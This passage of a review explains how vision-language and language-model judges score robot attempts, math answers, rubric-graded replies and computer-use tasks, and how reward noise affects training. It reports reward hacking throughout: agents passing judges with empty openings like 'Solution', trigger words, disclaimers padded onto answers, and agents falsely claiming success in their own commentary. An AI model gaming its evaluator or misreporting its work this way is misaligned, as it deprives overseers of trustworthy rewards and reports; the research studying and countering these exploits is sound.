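Part of the gap between the best score of 0.77 and the AUROC of 0.965 arises because they are different metrics. If the scores of successes and failures both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.965 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.90 at the best cut-off and less at any other.

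Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the recordings. Chen and colleagues measured success detection on one collection, and in FailBench the same judge's score varies widely between sources. Gemma scored 0.95 on one set of real recordings and 0.58 on another, and Gemini ranged from 0.90 to 0.60. A test on Gemma's best source alone would have made it look like an excellent judge. The type of robot does not seem to be the main cause. FailBench includes 300 attempts by the same family of low-cost arms that Chen and colleagues used, and on those Gemma scored 0.78 and Gemini 0.71.

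The methods differed too. Most of the FailBench judges gave a written verdict, while Chen and colleagues used token probabilities and a model four times the size of the largest Qwen model in FailBench. Running their score on the FailBench recordings would show how much of the gap is due to the method.

### Contact, and the benefit of the doubt

The hardest source in FailBench consists of 124 recordings in which a person steers a robot arm through steps such as aligning, twisting and pulling parts on an assembly board. The 13 judges averaged 0.52, barely better than guessing, and none exceeded 0.60. In later runs on the same recordings, Gemma reached 0.61 with no change to the method and 0.65 with the surroundings blacked out. These scores are still very poor for a judge whose verdicts would train a robot to assemble things.

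This is probably because the deciding evidence takes up very little of the picture. Opening a drawer changes a large part of the image, but a peg that has gone in may differ from one that stopped just short by only a few dozen pixels. Some of the evidence may not be visible. Four of the sources also recorded contact forces or sound, but the judges received only images and text.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning that Gemma wrote before its wrong verdicts, and they describe a tendency to pass an attempt when the evidence is unclear. In one case, the robot had left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning mentioned that the toy might be inside or only at the opening, but ended in a verdict of success without resolving which. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The apple was absent from every later frame, yet the reasoning described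 it as clearly visible in the bowl.

The team read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, and makes no statistical claim from them. Their other results offer some evidence of the bias. One source contains 30 household attempts, all of which failed, but Gemini 3 Flash passed 18 of them in the main test and 13 in a rerun. Not every judge has this bias, since two of the specialised judges labelled almost every attempt a failure.

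More reasoning does not obviously help. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters before wrong verdicts and 1,464 before correct ones. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, because harder videos may lead to longer reasoning.

### Why the specialists did worse

All five specialised judges scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Such a comparison could merely reflect the age or size of the models, so Navasardyan and colleagues also tested the model from which each specialist was made, with the same prompt and settings:

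| Specialised judge | Model it started from | Balanced accuracy, specialist | Balanced accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to mean much by themselves. But Guardian's near tie with the original model depends on two sources that Guardian's makers released. Without them, Guardian scores 0.596 and the original model scores 0.639. The specialists seem to have learned what failure looks like in one collection and lost some of the more general ability they started with.

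RoboReward is a partial exception to this reading, because it did no better than its starting model even on 100 clips from its own test set, where both scored 0.710. But it was built to give grades, which FailBench reduces to a yes or a no. A judge could be better than its starting model at telling a 2 from a 4 without being any better at deciding between yes and no.

Published scores had hidden some of the weakness. RoboFAC's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set of 960 failures and 244 successes, on which a judge that always answered "failure" would score 79.7%. FailBench took a balanced set of 60 recordings from the same source, and RoboFAC labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

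It is sensible for anyone choosing a judge today to start with a strong general model rather than a small specialist, then test it on recordings of their own robot. This result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that their real arms improved under RoboReward, since a judge that is mediocre across 14 sources can still be good enough for a single drawer task.

### Cheap repairs

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) let a robot's policy practise inside a world model, a video generator they trained to predict what the robot's cameras would show after given movements. These imagined attempts came with no record of joint positions and no physical object to inspect, so a judge had to decide which had succeeded. The policy then learned to copy the attempts that passed.

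Their judge was a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters. It was not accurate enough at first, so they fine-tuned it on labelled attempts by the real robot. When they checked its written yes-or-no verdicts against their own labels on 40 attempts, the result was:

| | Judge returns yes | Judge returns no |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded (22) | 15 | 7 |
| Failed (18) | 8 | 10 |

This is a balanced accuracy of 0.62, and more than a third of the attempts the judge passed were failures. Guo and colleagues therefore passed an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, and they report that this removed a large share of the false positives on the same 40 attempts. A stricter cut-off cannot make the judge accept successes it already rejects, and it will usually make the judge reject a few more.

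Rejecting some real successes in order to keep out more failures is worthwhile when attempts are easy to generate. The team generated 500 imagined attempts per task in each round, so losing some real successes hardly mattered, whereas the policy was trained to copy every failure that got through. Average success over five tasks on the real robot rose from 46% to 87% in two rounds, compared with 75% for a policy that copied only its real successes. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the cut-off from that of the extra attempts. The same strictness could ruin training for an agent that starts with almost no successes, because it might never receive a reward.

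Cropping addresses the problem of evidence that occupies only a small part of the image. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a model four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and had it draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the robot had succeeded. The judge then received only that region from fixed cameras, but the full image from moving ones. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

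The benefit was very uneven. One simulated source gained 10.7 percentage points, and one set of bin-picking recordings lost 4.5. On the assembly recordings the score rose from 0.567 to 0.591, so cropping did little to solve the contact problem. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked nearly as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop removed most of the gain. The improvement therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than showing the part in more detail.

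A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single judge in that comparison, at about three times the cost. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. These repairs are worth having, but together with the cut-off they suggest that adjusting the input and output of current judges adds a few points, while scores vary much more between types of task.

### The judge as the only reward

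All the accuracy figures so far were measured on existing recordings. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder test. Its robots started with random movements and had no demonstrations or success signal, and their only reward was the judge's estimate of progress.

The judge, also called SOLE-R1, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short account of what has changed and whether the change helps, then estimates progress as a percentage, which can be negative. The reward is this percentage, clipped and scaled. An agent therefore keeps collecting reward as long as it stays in a state with a high estimate. The plain probability was risky in the mug example for the same reason. Schroeder and colleagues also tried rewarding changes in progress but found the simpler reward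 sufficient.

### Teaching a judge what failure looks like

Much of the work went into the training data. For simulated kitchen tasks, the team inserted bursts of random movement at various points in good demonstrations. Some of the resulting attempts recovered and others failed. The simulator recorded every position, so the team could calculate progress from the distances between gripper and object and between object and goal.

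Real videos contain no such record, so the team used the share of the video that had elapsed as the label and made setbacks by playing segments backwards. A reversed clip of a drawer opening shows a drawer closing, and its labels fall. Together these methods turned about 41,000 videos into 1.2 million examples of written reasoning with a progress estimate. General exercises in spatial reasoning and comparing pictures brought the total to 4 million.

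Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the written reasoning and the estimate. The estimate is only a few tokens at the end of a long text, so it had little influence on this stage. The second stage used reinforcement learning on the judge itself, with a reward that was highest when its estimate p̂ matched the known progress p:

$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = \alpha\, e^{-|\hat p - p| / \tau}$$

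Here α sets the size of the reward and τ sets how quickly it falls as the error grows. Answers in the right format received a small additional reward.

### Forty tasks from a random start

The team tested SOLE-R1 as a judge on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm, including opening windows, pressing buttons and picking up cans. None of the tasks was in its training data. Agents trained on SOLE-R1's estimates reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks. They reached that rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini. The Gemini models were Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

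Robometer and RoboReward produced almost no success outside the Meta-World simulator, where they and ReWiND, another trained judge, exceeded 40% success on four tasks. Robometer had done much better with a real arm, but that arm already succeeded at the task one time in five. Helping a robot repeat its occasional successes is much easier for a judge than guiding random movements towards a first one.

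The comparison counted an attempt as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it lifted a can and then dropped it. This favours high success rates for every judge. The simulated results average three training runs per task, while each real-robot result comes from a single run.

The judges also received different inputs. On ten simple tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini judged best when given two frames from one outside camera. Adding the camera on the robot's wrist made the results worse, and the models sometimes described several robots where there was one. The team used the two-frame version throughout, which seems fair to the general models. These models were also at a disadvantage because they were slower. SOLE-R1 took about one second per frame, while Gemini 3 Pro took about eight and GPT-5 about nine. On the real arm, the general models therefore judged only half of the frames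 and still needed more than twice as long.

### Measuring whether the agent fooled the judge

To find out why agents failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared two averages for each task. Perceived success is the judge's highest progress estimate during an attempt by the final policy, averaged over attempts. True success is the same calculation with the ground-truth reward, which the agent never received. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the agent has found behaviour that exploits the judge. If both are low, the judge's estimates are mostly right to be low, but they have not given the agent enough guidance to succeed.

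Most failures under GPT-5 and Gemini were of the exploiting kind. Most of those under SOLE-R1 were cases of weak guidance, such as an agent that kept tapping a handle or hovering near an object while its score stayed low. The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. These are the shares for each judge:

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
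|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on a scene that only resembled success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the frames contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The percentages are based on few attempts per judge, but the difference in the fourth row is large and consistent with the example of the apple in the bowl. If a judge mistakes a hidden object for a lifted one, an agent trained on its verdicts can learn to hide the object every time.

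Agents exploited SOLE-R1 much more often when its training data left out the attempts with inserted random movements, even though the data still included the reversed videos. The agents learned to hover near the target or line objects up without finishing the task. Exploitation also increased when the general reasoning exercises were left out. Leaving out the written reasoning, by contrast, mainly made the estimates flatter and less useful as guidance. The result for random movements supports the lesson from success classifiers that a judge needs realistic negatives, and it suggests that Qwen3-VL's pretraining alone did not supply them.

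Low perceived success is limited evidence that a judge is robust. The agent may have failed to find a way to score highly during that run because a flat, noisy reward kept it from searching very far. On those tasks, an agent that explored better or trained longer might still have found attempts that SOLE-R1 would overrate.

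## Language models as judges of answers and computer tasks

A judge of written answers receives the whole answer, whereas a camera may not show a robot's judge whether a peg went into its hole. But the agent writes the answer and can put anything in it, including a claim that it has succeeded. Computer tasks, such as buying something on a website, combine both difficulties, because the judge receives only a few screens from a much larger system, along with the agent's own commentary.

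### Three jobs

A language model can compare an answer with a reference, assess a solution without a reference, or decide whether an agent completed a task on a computer:

| Job | The judge receives | The attempt | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a reference | A question about a train's speed, the reference "72 km/h" and the agent's answer | "It averages 72 kilometres an hour" | Yes |
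| Assess a solution | A question about the angle between two lines and a worked solution | Calculates about 114.8°, then gives 120° as the answer | No |
| Judge a computer task | An instruction to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, the agent's actions and the last screen | Finds the right box, puts it in the cart and stops | No |

Comparing an answer with a reference is the easiest job for a judge, since the reference already contains the result. A program that matches characters would need even less computation, but it would reject the train answer for spelling out the units.

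The angle problem comes from *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The judge correctly rejected the solution because the cosine of 120° is −0.5, while the working gives about −0.41. But it missed an earlier mistake, a wrong sign in the direction of the second line, and copied that sign into its own working. With the correct sign, the angle is 90°.

The cereal task comes from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). The judge marked the attempt as successful and wrote that the agent had bought the cereal.

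### Verifiers for school mathematics

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for judging solutions in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected about 8,500 school math problems with answers and had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem. A program labelled a solution correct if its final number matched the answer. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict this label from the problem and the solution alone. For a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest. With the verifier choosing its answers, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

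The labels counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number, even by faulty reasoning. Having the verifier choose among more solutions improved the results up to about 400 solutions, and beyond that the results got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a larger search turned up more solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly, as happens with the pattern of dark ovals in the toy portrait example.

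That verifier returned a score without any explanation. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Lunjun Zhang and colleagues had the verifier write out a check of the solution before its "yes" or "no", and used the probability of "yes" as the score. It picked out correct solutions more reliably than verifiers that returned only a score. Writing out its reasoning lets a verifier redo the arithmetic instead of judging the solution by its appearance. Pan and colleagues trained a small model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. Within 100 training steps, its verdicts shrank to bare statements that the answer was correct or wrong, and they were less accurate than those of a version that reasoned.

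### Empty answers that pass

An agent can fool a judge even when the judge has a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The agent was a language model learning to solve problems, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference. The agent's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept passing these answers.

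The team then tested other judges with ten empty answers on questions from five test sets. The ten were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, three English openings, and single words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers anything, so every "yes" is a false positive. The accuracy figures below come from VerifyBench, a separate test with ordinary answers, and the last column gives the highest rate for any one empty answer on any one test set:

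| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers passed, average | Empty answers passed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All six judges are within about three percentage points of each other in accuracy on ordinary answers, so this accuracy gives no way to predict which of them would accept a lone colon as a correct answer.

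Removing the question from the judge's input helped much more in mathematics than in general reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 87.6% to 0% on school math problems, from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder ones, and from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Perhaps a judge given both the question and the reference sometimes checks whether those two agree and returns "yes" without using the answer.

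Two other remedies were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger models were not always safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined few false positives with good accuracy, but the false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

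Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by adding the missing negative examples to the training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it "no". They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary examples to make Master-RM-7B. None of the ten test answers was in the new data. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same model on the ordinary examples alone, passed only 1.1% of the empty answers, though its worst case was 11.5%. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from training on ordinary examples, and the new negatives removed most of the remaining errors.

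Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest judge in these tests, came out in May 2025, so the rates do not describe the models available as judges in late 2026. A rule against very short answers would also stop this exploit, but agents can find others that the rule would miss, and fixed rules also create new ways to exploit the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images and rewarded them for citing visual evidence, which a program checked by keyword. For the smallest model, this reward raised the share of answers that exploited the reward from 25.5% to 27.7%, and on ambiguous questions from 30.6% to 36.7%. Having a vision-language model check the meaning of the evidence reduced exploitation, although the team tested this on a different task, answering questions about charts.

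### Scoring by rubric

Many useful answers have no single reference. A judge can instead mark them against a rubric, a list of criteria for the question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual calculation. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here s_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, 3 for explaining why this matters and 2 for advising the reader to consult a doctor. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7.

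Each criterion is easier to judge than the whole answer, but an agent can often meet another criterion by adding a sentence. For example, it can meet a criterion about consulting a doctor by attaching the same disclaimer to every answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight was on what an answer should contain. After training, the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but much less concise, less accurate and worse overall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier case in which models added long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge.

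The judges without the rubric are also learned, so their preferences are not ground truth. *Rubric Dropout* therefore grades each answer twice during training, with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two grades suggests that the agent is learning to exploit the training judge, whereas a constant gap might only mean that one judge is stricter. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in the judge, which makes it easier to identify when exploitation starts.

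*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list of criteria varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Both methods still require someone to decide what a good answer is, because a rubric only divides that decision into smaller ones.

### Judging what happened on a screen

An agent's designer can use a judge's verdicts on computer tasks as rewards or, as in *VLAW*, to choose which attempts the agent learns to copy. In 2024, Jiayi Pan and colleagues tested such judges on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites. According to Lù and colleagues, the best judge agreed with WebArena's handwritten checks 80.6% of the time. The same year, in *DigiRL*, Hao Bai and colleagues used a vision-language model's verdicts as the reward for an agent that operated Android phones. The agent succeeded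 67.2% of the time, compared with 17.7% after training on human demonstrations alone.

Precision, the share of attempts passed by the judge that actually succeeded, matters most for both uses because training reinforces false positives. In the example of 100 attempts at the drawer, precision was 67% and recall, the share of successful attempts that the judge passed, was 80%.

Lù and colleagues measured both. Four agents made 1,302 attempts at 351 web tasks, and six experts reviewed the attempts. The team then compared 12 judges with the experts. These are some of the results:

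| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Jiayi Pan and colleagues' design, with GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Handwritten checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |

For every judge, more than 30% of the attempts it passed were failures. The handwritten checks passed fewer failures but rejected almost half of the successes. One check accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park" and rejected a sentence that named the park correctly.

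Some false positives arose because the judge relied on the agent's own description of what it had done. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row and wrote that this was the right product, and a judge without the screenshot agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that the filter was applied, and the judge repeated this. As a judge, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 60.7% with no view of the page, so its verdicts apparently depended mostly on what the agent did and wrote.

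The errors also favoured some agents over others. On WebArena, the experts found that an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and one running on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put the rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, wrongly ranking the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher. If a single agent could learn either agent's behaviour, this judge would reward the worse behaviour more often.

### Better judges and imperfect reviewers

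*VeriCUA* (2026) uses a judge that inspects the application before writing its checks and can leave an attempt undecided. With undecided attempts counted as failures, the judge's precision was 90.6% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and 80.3% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. An ordinary vision-language judge had a precision of 79.3% and 68.2% on the same tasks.

The ordinary judge's precision fell to 42.9% on ScienceBoard, the third set, although it passed a slightly smaller share of the failures there (24.8%) than on OSWorld (27.9%). It also passed a smaller share of the successes, but precision fell mainly because fewer attempts succeeded. The published rates imply that about 24% of the ScienceBoard attempts succeeded, compared with 44% on OSWorld.

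This matters early in training, when an agent might succeed in only 5 of 100 attempts. At its OSWorld error rates, the ordinary judge would pass about 4 of the 5 successes and about 27 of the 95 failures. Only about one in eight rewards would go to a success, even though the judge's error rates had not changed.

The best figure comes from *CUA-Universe* (2026), whose judge filters training data. Human labellers checked 480 accepted attempts and rated 475 as complete successes and five as partial ones. Among 480 rejected attempts, they found 25 complete successes. The team did the labelling itself, so an outside check would be useful, but this is good evidence that judges can exceed 70% precision on computer tasks.

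Human reviewers also make mistakes. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts that reviewers for AgentRewardBench had marked as successes, and rejected eight. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot. The sample is small and only one person rechecked it, but the result suggests that some attempts counted as true positives in the AgentRewardBench figures were failures.

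Handwritten checks can make a judge look less accurate than it is. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a review of attempts that OSWorld's scripts had scored. Reviewers found no failures among the attempts that the scripts had passed, but one reviewer found 37 successes among the rejected attempts and another found 35, with 34 in common. In one case the agent had used typed commands instead of the graphical interface. If a judge correctly passed such an attempt, its verdict would be counted as a false positive.

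### One model that solves and judges

RARO used a single model as both agent and judge, but it had an expert's answers to compare against. Pan and colleagues use no reference answers during training. They start from the method of *TTRL*, which treats a model's most common answer as correct.

That method can give useful rewards even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the true answer is 15, and eight attempts give 12 three times and five other wrong answers once each. The method uses 12 as the label, so it wrongly rewards three attempts but correctly gives the other five 0. But training rewards agreement, so the answers gradually converge, and once all eight attempts give 12, all eight rewards are wrong.

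Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. When they trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on majority answers, the share of correct rewards fell from nearly 95% to about 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed at about 70%. Discarding questions with a weak majority helped only at first, because once a model converges on a wrong answer, that answer has a strong majority.

CoVerRL adds a judge, which is the same model with a different instruction. For each question, training goes through these steps:

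1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model judges up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If at least half fail, the program drops the question.
3. The model also judges a solution with the rarest answer, as many times as it judged majority solutions. It gets a reward for accepting the majority solutions and for rejecting the rare one.
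4. After each verdict of "wrong", the model writes six revised solutions and gets a reward for those that reach the provisional label.
5. One update uses the rewards from solving, judging and revising.

The third step trains the verifier on labels from the vote, but the verifier can still learn to disagree with the majority. It judges one solution at a time, without knowing how many others agreed with it. Across thousands of questions the majority is usually right, so sound reasoning predicts the label better than any particular mistake does. The verifier can then apply what it learned from the other questions to one where the majority is wrong.

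The experiments fit this explanation. Over training, the verifier went from catching about 22% of wrong solutions to catching nearly 50%, while rejecting only about 5% of correct ones. The share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%. When the team stopped training the verifier, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 69.0% to 64.6%, slightly below the 65.1% from majority voting alone.

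Balancing positive and negative examples also seems to matter. A comparison method that used majority labels without balancing them ended with a verifier that rejected almost everything, and its final accuracy fell nearly to zero. The method also used a different learning algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

These are average accuracies on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions:

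| Model | Before training | Majority voting alone | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after checking and revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

Pan and colleagues report gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points over majority voting, but those gains include the effect of letting the model revise its answers. Its first answers improved by 2.7 to 3.8 points, which is a better measure of how much training on the cleaner labels improved its problem solving.

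### Learning to solve by learning to check

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, removed the reward for solving altogether. Their models wrote solutions to mathematics problems, then judged those solutions, and got a reward only when the verdict was right. The training data contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. For comparison, the team trained the same models in the usual way, with a reward for correct solutions. These are the averages on six sets of problems:

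| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, training only to check worked about as well as training to solve, and it produced much shorter answers. But on one set of hard competition problems, the largest model scored 18.1% after learning to solve and 11.7% after learning to check. Alternating the two kinds of training gave the best average for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

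The benefit was weaker in the other direction, when the team trained the models to solve problems and tested them before and after on judging another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge barely changed, at about 46%, and the middle one's fell from 59.8% to 55.2%. The largest model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as it did from learning to check, so learning to solve may still improve judging in larger models.

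Learning to check solutions probably teaches a model to solve problems because checking requires working through the problem, and the model can use the same skill to catch a mistake halfway through its own solution. When given partial solutions containing deliberate mistakes, the largest model recovered more often after learning to check than after learning to solve.

### What enters the loop from outside

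The outside information in this experiment came from reference answers. A program checked every solution against them, and the result determined which verdicts earned a reward. The model never got a reward for solving a problem, but all its rewards depended on this check. Chen and colleagues therefore found another way to use reference answers, and did not show that a model can do without them.

CoVerRL uses no reference answers in training, but people chose the questions from a standard collection of mathematics problems whose short final answers a program can compare and count. The models had also learned enough mathematics from pretraining on human writing for the majority answer to be right most of the time. If it had usually been wrong, the third step would have taught the verifier to prefer mistakes.

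From these starting points, the loop can spread the model's existing knowledge from questions it handles well to those it handles badly. But it provides no new evidence about a mistake the model makes both when solving and when checking. In the angle problem, the solution and the check contained the same sign error, and the check rejected the solution only because the solution's final answer did not match its working. If the final answer had been the calculated angle, the check might well have passed the solution.

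## Why an accurate judge can be a bad reward

Every judge described so far makes mistakes, yet many agents trained on such judges improved. Others collapsed, like the agent that learned to write "Solution" and stop. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, since the judge that passed those empty answers judged 94% of ordinary answers correctly. Accuracy matters less than whether the agent can make the judge's mistakes more frequent by changing its behaviour.

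### Mistakes the agent cannot influence

Suppose a judge passes a share t of successful attempts and a share f of failed ones, and these shares stay the same whatever the agent does. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its average reward is

$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

In the example of 100 drawer attempts, t was 0.80 and f was 0.10. The average reward is then 0.24 if the agent succeeds 20% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds 50% of the time. That is an increase of 0.21, compared with 0.30 under a perfect judge. The mistakes weaken the signal, but the agent still has to succeed more often to raise its average reward.

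Statisticians call t − f Youden's index, or J. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so any judge that beats guessing has a J above zero. If J is below zero, the agent earns more reward by failing than by succeeding.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so f cancels out. In their simplified model, the probability b of a wrong answer changes at the rate

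$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, b falls towards zero however noisy the judge is. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Nothing changes when b is 1, because an agent that never answers correctly has no success to reinforce. In their experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to write Python programs from randomly corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below.

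Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not the eventual outcome. This is roughly right, but Gupta and Joshi (2026) found many exceptions in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. One model reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems when the rewards for 40% of the questions were wrong, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. In a third experiment, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives. At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

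A designer who knows t and f can correct for random errors by replacing each reward r with (r − f)/(t − f). With the drawer figures, a "yes" is worth 1.29 and a "no" −0.14, so successes average exactly 1 and failures exactly 0. If J is close to zero, dividing by it makes individual rewards vary widely. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested a correction of this kind and a steadier one that needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report gains of between 1.2 and 2.8 points with real checkers. Both corrections assume that the judge is equally likely to pass every kind of failure.

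### Mistakes the agent can learn to cause

Real judges break that assumption. For example, a judge might pass 90% of successes, 95% of attempts that open the wrong drawer and 2% of all other failures. If 100 attempts by an untrained agent include 20 successes, 4 that open the wrong drawer and 76 other failures, the judge passes only about 7% of the failures and has a balanced accuracy of 0.92. But the agent receives an average reward of 0.95 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.90 for opening the right one. If training leads it to always open the wrong drawer, the false-positive rate rises to 95% and J falls below zero, even though the judge hasn't changed.

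Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by adding them to a judge that was otherwise always right. They trained two language models to add and subtract long decimals. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. In one series of runs, the judge also passed any answer containing a particular word.

The choice of word mattered a lot. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's final accuracy was 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "python", the agent learned to write out a program and then invent its output, rather than simply adding the word to its usual answer. With "Certainly", it put the word in front of mostly correct working, and learning stalled because almost every answer earned full reward.

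To explain the pattern, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. For each phrase they measured how often it appeared before training and whether answers that contained it were right more often than other answers to the same question. The results tended to fall out like this:

| | Phrase goes with right answers | Phrase goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
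| Rare before training | Phrase spreads, accuracy stalls | Phrase dies out, little harm |

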